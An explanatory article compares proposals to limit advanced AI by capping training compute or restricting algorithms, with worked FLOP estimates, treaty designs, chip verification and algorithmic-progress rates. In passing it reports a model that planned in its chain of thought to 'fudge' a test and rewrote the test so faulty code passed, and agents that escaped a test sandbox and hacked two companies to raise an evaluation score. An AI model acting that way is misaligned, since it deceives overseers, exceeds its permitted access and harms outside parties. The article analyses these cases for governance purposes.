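# Limiting advanced AI by capping training compute or by restricting algorithms

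## What the proposals would limit, and why

Most proposals to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) restrict computation, algorithms or both. A compute cap forbids training an AI model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. An algorithm restriction forbids researching, publishing or implementing certain techniques for building AI. Some backers hope to keep AI below a certain level of ability, while others would let ability grow and object only to systems that seem unsafe.

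### Training, compute and algorithms

A modern AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights automatically. A computer feeds the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, repeating this over trillions of fragments. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question put to a chatbot. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the computer only calculates outputs.

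Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For the commonest kind of language model, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them need about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP.

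"Algorithms", in this debate, covers nearly everything else that developers can improve without buying more chips. It includes the internal design of the model, the rule for adjusting the weights, the choice of data, and the later rounds of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Better algorithms reach a given ability with fewer operations, and researchers call this algorithmic progress. They fold it together with training compute into a single quantity:

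effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Methods from a chosen reference year have an efficiency of 1. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It should produce a model about as capable as one trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP using the reference year's methods.

Because the two terms multiply, their growth factors multiply too. If developers triple their training compute in a year and double the efficiency of their methods, effective compute grows sixfold. It would still double under a rule that froze training compute, and triple under one that froze methods instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base much of their plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* on this point. They argue that if only one factor is limited, AI can go on improving through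 the other.

The formula is a simplification. It represents efficiency as one number, but some methods help only in very large training runs, so their efficiency at 10^21 FLOP is a poor guide to their efficiency at 10^25. It also leaves out the computation used at inference, and many current models do better on hard problems when they have more of it. The formula is still the most useful single relation for arguing about caps.

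### What a rule is for, and what it acts on

People who argue about limits often fail to separate the aim of a limit from its lever, meaning the thing inspectors would measure or forbid. A capability cap is meant to keep AI below some level of ability however safe a particular system seems, while a safety-only cap bans only the systems or methods that someone judges unsafe. The lever for either aim can be training compute or algorithms.

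Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours a halt, propose capping AI capability by restricting both compute and algorithms. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. It aims to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban on large runs would apply regardless of evidence about the individual model. It would lift only when the whole field had changed, for instance after researchers had built up years of success at alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

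The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also sets a threshold in FLOP, but uses it to identify which models need attention, not to prohibit a level of ability. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer that meets those duties may train as large a model as it can afford.

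Limits aimed only at safety can also apply to algorithms, as in current proposals to keep models' reasoning readable. Today's leading models usually solve a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and developers read these steps to catch misbehaviour. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a model that wrote in its chain of thought that it would "fudge" a test, then altered the test so that faulty code would pass. They worry that competition will push companies towards models that reason in some form other than human language, since such models might perform as well at lower cost. They discuss company agreements, national rules and international agreements to prevent this shift. A strict rule of this kind would ban training methods that make a model's reasoning unreadable.

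| Aim | Lever: training compute | Lever: algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold down ability, however safe a system seems | Ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | Ban on research that raises general ability (Scher and colleagues) |
| Stop only unsafe systems or methods | Threshold of 10^25 FLOP that triggers safety duties (EU AI Act) | Ban on training methods that make reasoning unreadable (a strict form of the measures that Delaney and colleagues discuss) |

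Some proposals do not fit the table because they state an aim without specifying what to limit to achieve it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to prohibit superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the prohibited system as one that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to match it, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Their summary gives no limit in FLOP and no list of restricted methods. A new federal agency would write the rules, and it would have to choose something to measure before anyone had built such a system.

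### Why the choice is now a practical one

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of AI then improving faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier" (the most capable AI of the day). Early copies carry 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

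OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. Most employees did not sign, and the seniority of those who did is more striking than their number. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz passed on a rough tally from the first day, when 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

The signatories make a modest request. They want governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but do not call for a slowdown now. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose criticism thezvi reprinted, called this soft-pedalling, given how many experts think AI could destroy civilisation. The signatories also do not specify what a slowdown would consist of. A government that took up their request would have to decide whether to cap training compute, forbid certain methods, or do something else, and build a way to check compliance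 well before it was needed.

The letter came soon after OpenAI disclosed a security incident. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company said on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its model training in response, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

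Detailed proposals came within days. The AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenarios of AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which defines "pacing" as moderating the time at which AI above a specified capability level appears in a given jurisdiction. Pacing in this sense is a cap on capability that changes over time. The paper lists many things a rule could act on besides total training compute and algorithms, including the supply of chips, the share of a company's computing power that goes to research, the measured ability of models, the use of AI to do AI research, and the human researchers themselves.

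Methods became an urgent concern in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relayed a report that OpenAI had built it with "recurrent depth", a design in which the model passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more before it has to write anything down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023, which would mean that Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning. Even so, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes an assessment of the released model that found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". A cap on training compute would not have prevented this decrease, because it came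 from the model's design and not from the size of the training run.

### Why some people want limits and others oppose them all

Supporters' deepest worry is that humanity could permanently lose control of an AI system much more capable than people. Scher and colleagues argue that because an automated process produces a model's weights, nobody can read from them why the model made a particular choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, and the same faults in a much more capable system could lead to that loss of control. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at top AI conferences put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The survey is decent evidence that worry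 about the danger is common in the field, but weak evidence of how large the danger is, because the answers are opinions about an unprecedented event. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance far too high, since regulators of nuclear plants act on risks hundreds of times less likely.

This problem would get worse if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, because each generation could speed up the next and leave people less time to notice and correct a fault. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* stress this reason most. Scher and colleagues also argue for acting early, because once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, governments must police inference as well as training, which would take much more intrusive measures. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce such a model.

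The signatories argue against leaving limits to the companies, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. "No individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", wrote Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, in a comment on the letter. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made a similar argument in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, calling coordinated pacing likely the only mechanism able to prevent a catastrophe.

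Other supporters care more about cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass unemployment or the concentration of power, and a limit would give more time to deal with these as well. Supporters disagree about how long the delay should be and when it should begin. Scher and colleagues are prepared for a halt lasting decades. Members of the AI Futures Project agree that the world should slow AI development aggressively from about the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI. Their median forecasts place that point between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start today.

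Opponents of any limit mostly point to China. David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar", said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts". He repeated this argument in July 2026 after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that beat leading American systems on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks also believes any federal regulation would harm American innovation and delay the benefits of AI. Supporters of limits concede part of this, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of useful AI and of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own treaty.

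The two sides hardly differ on the size of the lead. The AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months, and Scher and colleagues think an American pause would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The two sides disagree about how much the lead depends on America developing AI at full speed. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so China would slow down too and might need about a year to catch up. American companies are also poorly protected against theft by foreign states, and a faster race could give China stronger models to steal. Sacks's objection applies most strongly to a limit that the United States adopts alone. Under a treaty that bound both countries, the worry would be cheating. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume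 that the other is hiding chips, so they build their agreement around what inspectors can find and count.

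## How a cap on training compute would work

Inspectors can find and count chips far more easily than they can find and assess software. Anyone can copy a program across a border in seconds at almost no cost, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. A government can also withhold chips from a buyer, which it can't easily do with a published idea. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

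### Counting the operations

The rule of thumb for training compute contains a 6 because each weight takes part in about six operations for every fragment of text. Making the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, makes a good worked example because its developer published the numbers. It has 671 billion weights, but its design uses only 37 billion of them for any one fragment, so only those 37 billion enter the sum. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments:

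6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues give a total of 3 × 10^24 for the same model. Someone who put all 671 billion weights into the formula would get an answer 18 times too high, so an inspector has to know a model's design as well as its size.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware used. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, on a version of the H100 made for export to China. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The two estimates differ by less than a fifth, which is close enough for applying limits that are at least a factor of ten apart.

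It is harder to agree on which operations belong to a run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard and that most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. A cap that counted only this stage would give developers a reason to move computation into later ones. Scher and colleagues therefore count every process that adjusts the weights, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training with rewards).

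Aguirre would also count the computation behind the training data. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. The accounting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* add the computation used to train the large model to the small model's total. Under Scher and colleagues' definition, the computation used to generate those outputs would seem to count as inference and so fall outside the cap.

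### Setting the threshold

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit compute instead. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) object to using tests of dangerous abilities as the trigger, because such tests miss dangers nobody has thought of. They would use broad ability tests to revise the compute threshold, lowering it when a model reaches a known score with less compute than before.

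Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement forbids any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025, used three times that much. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the frontier because they think models of that size are safe when built with 2025 methods, and because they wanted a margin for better algorithms. They call their numbers guesses. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for limits below the existing maximum, since it required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

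A lower cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments couldn't recall the published copies, but they could stop anyone from improving them substantially.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission. The developer must give officials the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total compute. It may use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing before training starts. Officials can examine the model during training and order a pause if they see worrying abilities.

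Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Sixteen H100 chips take about a week to reach that threshold if the developer uses low-precision arithmetic that gets about 10^15 useful operations a second from each chip. Scher and colleagues think hobbyists would not reach it by accident, and models trained with about this much compute have so far seemed harmless.

### Two other caps

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, set the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP two years earlier, with regulation starting at 10^21. His treaty is stricter in one important way: it forbids states to possess or use systems above the ceiling, as well as to develop them. If governments adopted it today, they would have to switch off the leading chatbots, which Scher and colleagues would leave running. His treaty provides much less for verification. States would report their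 own large concentrations of chips. After signing, they would negotiate the rules for outside investigators and the creation of an agency to check compliance. A yearly conference would review the ceiling.

Aguirre proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than the other two caps, and would also bar any AI system from running at more than 10^20 operations a second. A training cap alone would not stop an owner from running a finished model very fast or connecting many copies into one larger system.

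The speed limit is also high, equal to the output of about 100,000 H100s at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. A model that uses 100 billion weights per fragment needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to write one, so a system at the limit could write 500 million fragments a second. Aguirre aims to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he concedes that caps this high probably wouldn't stop AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. He relies on strict legal liability and a licensing system to address that risk.

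### Finding the chips and gathering them

To enforce a cap on training compute, a government has to know who has enough chips to exceed it. Article V of Scher and colleagues' draft would require any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Large sites are easy to find. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a data centre with 100,000 of them uses as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect its transmission lines and waste heat. Finding smaller sites takes police work, such as tracing sales records, interviewing technicians, running sting operations against smugglers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect governments to start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those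 above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. But their Article V allows only 120 days for all of it, which looks unrealistic given this timetable.

Small clusters matter because 1,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days and 100 can do it in four months. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could reliably find a hidden cluster of 1,000. They think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A determined state could therefore probably break the cap on a small scale without being noticed. Catching up with the frontier in secret would be much harder, since 1,000 chips would need about three years for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

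Gathering the chips would disrupt their owners less than one might expect. Large data centres would stay where they are, under the same owners, but with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. Owners of small clusters would move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

New chips would be the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Scher (2025) estimates in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make the processors, though he calls this speculative. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China's own chip industry would add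 more sites for them to monitor.

### Telling training from inference

The agreement lets owners go on running existing models, so inspectors would need to be sure that a chatbot service wasn't a disguised training run. The traffic between chips is a good clue. In a typical large training run, groups of chips work on different batches of data and exchange their adjustments to the weights after every step, which takes very fast connections. Groups that only run a model for users have little to exchange. Inspectors could therefore limit the speed of the connections between groups of, say, 64 chips. This would barely affect running existing models, but it would make a large training run very inefficient.

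Operators could also declare what their chips had computed, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the work elsewhere to see whether the results matched. Chips with reliable built-in monitoring of their activity would be better still, but Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to develop ones that a hostile government couldn't easily tamper with. If no method gives enough assurance, Article VII requires the owner to switch the chips off.

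Scher acknowledges that these methods are at an early stage. Slow connections would be much less useful if developers learned to train well across loosely connected groups of chips. Training by practice and reward is also hard to police, because much of its computation goes to the model's own attempts at tasks, and these look a lot like inference.

Inspectors face a bigger problem if running an existing model is itself dangerous. Scher and colleagues judged that in August 2025 no model obviously seemed capable of speeding up AI research substantially, so policing training was enough. The warning in *Pacing the Frontier* a year later makes that judgement look out of date, and an agreement signed now would probably have to cover inference too.

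### When someone breaks the rules

A country that suspected a hidden data centre could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each inspection would need the unanimous approval of the agreement's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious weakness. The draft only partly compensates by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and giving them all the information inspectors collect.

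If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. Article XII also allows countries, as a last resort, to sabotage or seize the chips, or to destroy them by military force, and the other parties agree not to retaliate. That threat might well deter a small state, but an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, even if both had signed the agreement. Their compliance would depend mostly on each side's wish to avoid restarting the race.

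### Compute thresholds in present law

The EU's AI Act and American state laws use compute thresholds only to trigger extra duties. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including the compute used to generate artificial training data. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can change that figure without a new vote of the full Parliament.

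The United States has no federal threshold. President Biden introduced one by executive order in 2023, and President Trump revoked it. California's law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes operations used in later fine-tuning. New York's original bill combined the same figure with a test of training cost, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version covers the same models as California's law.

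Both states now use revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the threshold is $500 million a year, and New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on the other two. The Illinois law adds yearly independent audits. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign in June 2026 that the department had sued any state.

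| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on new training runs | Proposal |
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on development, possession and use | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP a second | Ban on training and running | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Risk assessment, incident reports, security | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
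| California | 10^26 operations | Safety and transparency disclosures | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 10^26 operations | Disclosures, risk documents, incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The strictest proposed bans start at one-tenth of the EU's training compute threshold and one-hundredth of California's. They would stop models that no current law singles out as needing extra care.

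### What a cap catches

A cap is most useful against abilities that nobody predicted. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model. Small versions could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability appeared rather suddenly when training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear because tests give no credit for nearly right answers. But those answers are often useless in practice, so the jump in correct ones still matters. A ban on larger training runs prevents such surprises without anyone having to predict them.

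A cap would also stop runs that add little or no danger. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, anyone could keep using DeepSeek-V3, but a university couldn't train an equivalent from scratch, even to study how its faults arise. Training some specialised scientific models would also exceed the limit. The company EvolutionaryScale reported using about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, a model that designs proteins.

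Article IV allows exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other uses that officials consider safe. Granting an exemption requires judging what a model might do before it exists, which counting operations was meant to avoid. Conversely, a small model built for a harmful purpose, such as designing toxins, could stay below every threshold.

### Cost and concentrated power

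A threshold at 10^26 FLOP would affect only a handful of rich companies, as supporters often say of compute rules in general, but Article IV would also cover much cheaper runs. At $2 to $3 an hour for each H100, a typical rental price in 2025, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs less than a million dollars. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $5,000 to $9,000 and would still need written approval from two governments unless it qualified for an exemption. Many university groups and small companies would therefore have to apply.

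The larger loss would be the AI that never gets built. Scher and colleagues concede this and also expect harm to industry and financial markets, but they don't estimate how much. In his talk, Scher compared a cap with the 1987 treaty that phased out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The CFC market was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion. Sales and share values aren't directly comparable. Scher guessed that the AI industry was roughly 30 times larger, so governments would be asking far more of it than they asked of chemical companies.

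Supporters reply that people would keep the AI they already have. Existing models could keep running, factories could keep making chips, and governments could pay owners who gave up their chips. This answers only part of the objection, because investors have paid for future models as well as present ones. Whether the remaining economic loss is acceptable depends on how likely a catastrophe is without a cap. At the 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues use, almost any economic loss would be acceptable, but someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 could reasonably reject a cap.

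Critics also worry about who would hold power under the agreement. It would put the world's AI chips under supervision, track researchers and give the United States and China a veto over most decisions. Countries outside it generally could not buy AI chips. Companies that already own large models could keep selling access to them, but newcomers could never train a competing model. Aguirre's version would require less access to private data, because a few hardware companies would do most of the checking and their chips would report only how much computing they did. But the chips would also need regular permission to keep working, so whoever controlled the permissions could switch off the chips of a competitor or a political opponent.

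Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports of sensitive technology, and they suggest narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards. The reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the new powers would exist until then without preventing anything, and governments seldom give up such powers.

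## How better algorithms weaken a compute cap

A compute cap stays fixed while training methods improve. If a model with some worrying ability takes 10^25 FLOP to train, a cap of 10^24 rules it out only until methods are ten times as efficient.

How soon a cap becomes ineffective depends on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody knows precisely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by between 3× and 60× a year. The studies behind those two numbers measured different things.

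### Where 3× and 60× come from

The lower number comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted the text in standard test collections. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of weights N and the number of text fragments D in its training data:

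L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. More weights or more data reduce the error, with diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying N and D at a steady yearly rate, so that a newer model behaves like an older one with more weights and more data. They fitted this rate to the 231 models and estimated that the compute needed for a given error halves about every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7× reduction each year, usually rounded up to 3×. The margin of error on the halving time is roughly 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction of 1.8× to 5.3×.

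This estimate covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls Parker Whitfill's critique on this point potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", since the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

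The higher number comes from Scher's December 2025 paper, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He asked how much less compute later models need to match an ability that some model has already reached, which he calls catch-up. He divided scores on an index that averages ten tests into levels five points apart. At each level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with record-low training compute. The slopes ranged from about 2× a year at one level to about 30,000× at another. The weighted average was 57×, but the median was 16×. His best guess is 20×, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2× and 200×.

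As a check, Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The later one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. However, it wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering and cost more to run than the older model. Part of the compute saved in training was therefore used at inference, which Scher didn't count.

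Scher's rate is higher partly because it includes later rounds of training and models that learned from a stronger model's outputs. A commenter on the post added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests, which would inflate the result. The commenter also thought the method unreliable because its answers varied so much, but agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up. Scher forecast that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability would fall 20-fold over the next year, and the commenter forecast a fall of about 13-fold.

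Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure progress among the most capable models instead. They combined 38 tests into one ability score, C, and related it to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain in ability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimated value of k is 0.168, and b rose by an estimated 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, each year. The analysis excludes models known to have learned from a stronger one. The estimate of k rests on just 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. Using only the second generation gives a fall of 4× a year, and using only the third gives 20×.

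Some of the progress that these studies attribute to better methods may come from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on scale-dependent algorithms, whose advantage grows with the size of the run. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues up to 10^23 FLOP, two such changes explain most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of 100,000. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimated progress at only 1.6× a year when the amount of data and model size stay the same. Estimates made while training runs were growing quickly could therefore be too high once a cap stops that growth.

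In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's own best guess is 10× a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. Ho attributes much of this to better training data.

The 60× rate fits a cap imposed after at least one company has trained the dangerous system. Followers catch up quickly partly because they can learn from the leader's outputs and know that the goal is reachable. If a worldwide cap stopped everyone before anyone had built such a system, they would have no leader to follow, and a rate between 3× and 10× is probably the better guide.

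### How long a margin lasts

As a worked example, assume that a dangerous system would need 10^27 FLOP with today's methods and that the cap is 10^24. The first number is purely an assumption, since nobody knows the true one. The margin is then a factor of 1,000, and it lasts:

years = log(1,000) ÷ log(yearly improvement in methods)

| Yearly improvement in methods | Margin lasts, with the cap | Margin lasts, if training compute also grows 5× a year | Cap after three years, if lowered to keep the margin | One H100 running for a year is enough after |
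|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 9.4 years |
| 10× | 3 years | 1.8 years | 10^21 FLOP | 4.5 years |
| 60× | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 2.5 years |

The third column shows the results if developers start from the same 10^24 FLOP but can use more each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says training compute for the largest models has recently grown 5× a year. At that rate, the cap delays developers by nearly four years if methods improve 3× a year, but by only about six months if they improve 60× a year. A cap is therefore most effective when progress comes mainly from more compute.

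Governments could respond by lowering the cap each year at the rate that methods improve. If methods improve 3× a year, the cap would take about four years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, the level below which Scher and colleagues would let anyone train without permission. At 10× a year, it would take two years. At 60× a year, the cap after three years would equal what a single H100 can compute in about an hour and a quarter, so the rule would cover student exercises.

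Officials would also have to know how fast algorithms are improving, so Scher and colleagues want them to test models from permitted runs to see what capabilities a given amount of compute can now produce. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. A lower cap also wouldn't eliminate models that developers had already trained legally under the old one.

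Lowering the cap stops working once a cluster small enough to go unmonitored can train a dangerous system. Sixteen H100s, the most an owner could keep outside a monitored site, can do about 10^24 FLOP in two years. Once the margin in the example is gone, an undeclared cluster of that size could train the dangerous system, however low the legal cap. To prevent this, governments would also have to shrink the permitted cluster. If they divided its size by three each year, it would fall from 16 chips to about one in two and a half years.

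By then, inspectors would be looking for single chips, and next they would be looking for consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is one of their reasons for wanting to restrict research as well as compute.

Cheaper chips make the problem somewhat worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in computing per dollar at about 1.3× a year. Cheaper chips don't change how many operations a cap allows, but together with a 3× yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, they cut the cost of reaching a given ability by about three quarters each year, so more groups could afford to break the rule.

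The table also assumes steady progress, but methods sometimes improve in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of progress at the usual rate. A yearly schedule can't allow for such an invention, and officials might learn of it only after somebody had used it.

Progress could also speed up if AI systems take over the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled this with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers, and AI progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency improves, the same uncertain rate that determines how long a cap lasts. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the compute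 that researchers need for experiments and for training new models, so it may overstate the danger under a strict cap. But it shows that freezing the number of chips wouldn't necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion.

### Gaps outside the training run

A cap on training compute doesn't limit how long a finished model may work on a problem. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some tests. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that laws built around the size of pre-training runs could become less effective at regulating the most capable models as developers adopt such methods. The EU's threshold counts compute used for training, and he thinks regulators would have to interpret that wording quite broadly to cover reasoning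 during use. Scher and colleagues' restrictions on research have a similar gap, because their definition of AI methods leaves out techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as better prompts.

How serious this gap is depends on how much inference a dangerous task needs. Barnett points out that if it needs a great deal, only large clusters could do it, and inspectors would already be watching those. That protection would weaken over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of test performance has been falling by 5× to 10× a year, and that better algorithms account for about 3× of that. Some harmful work is already cheap. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

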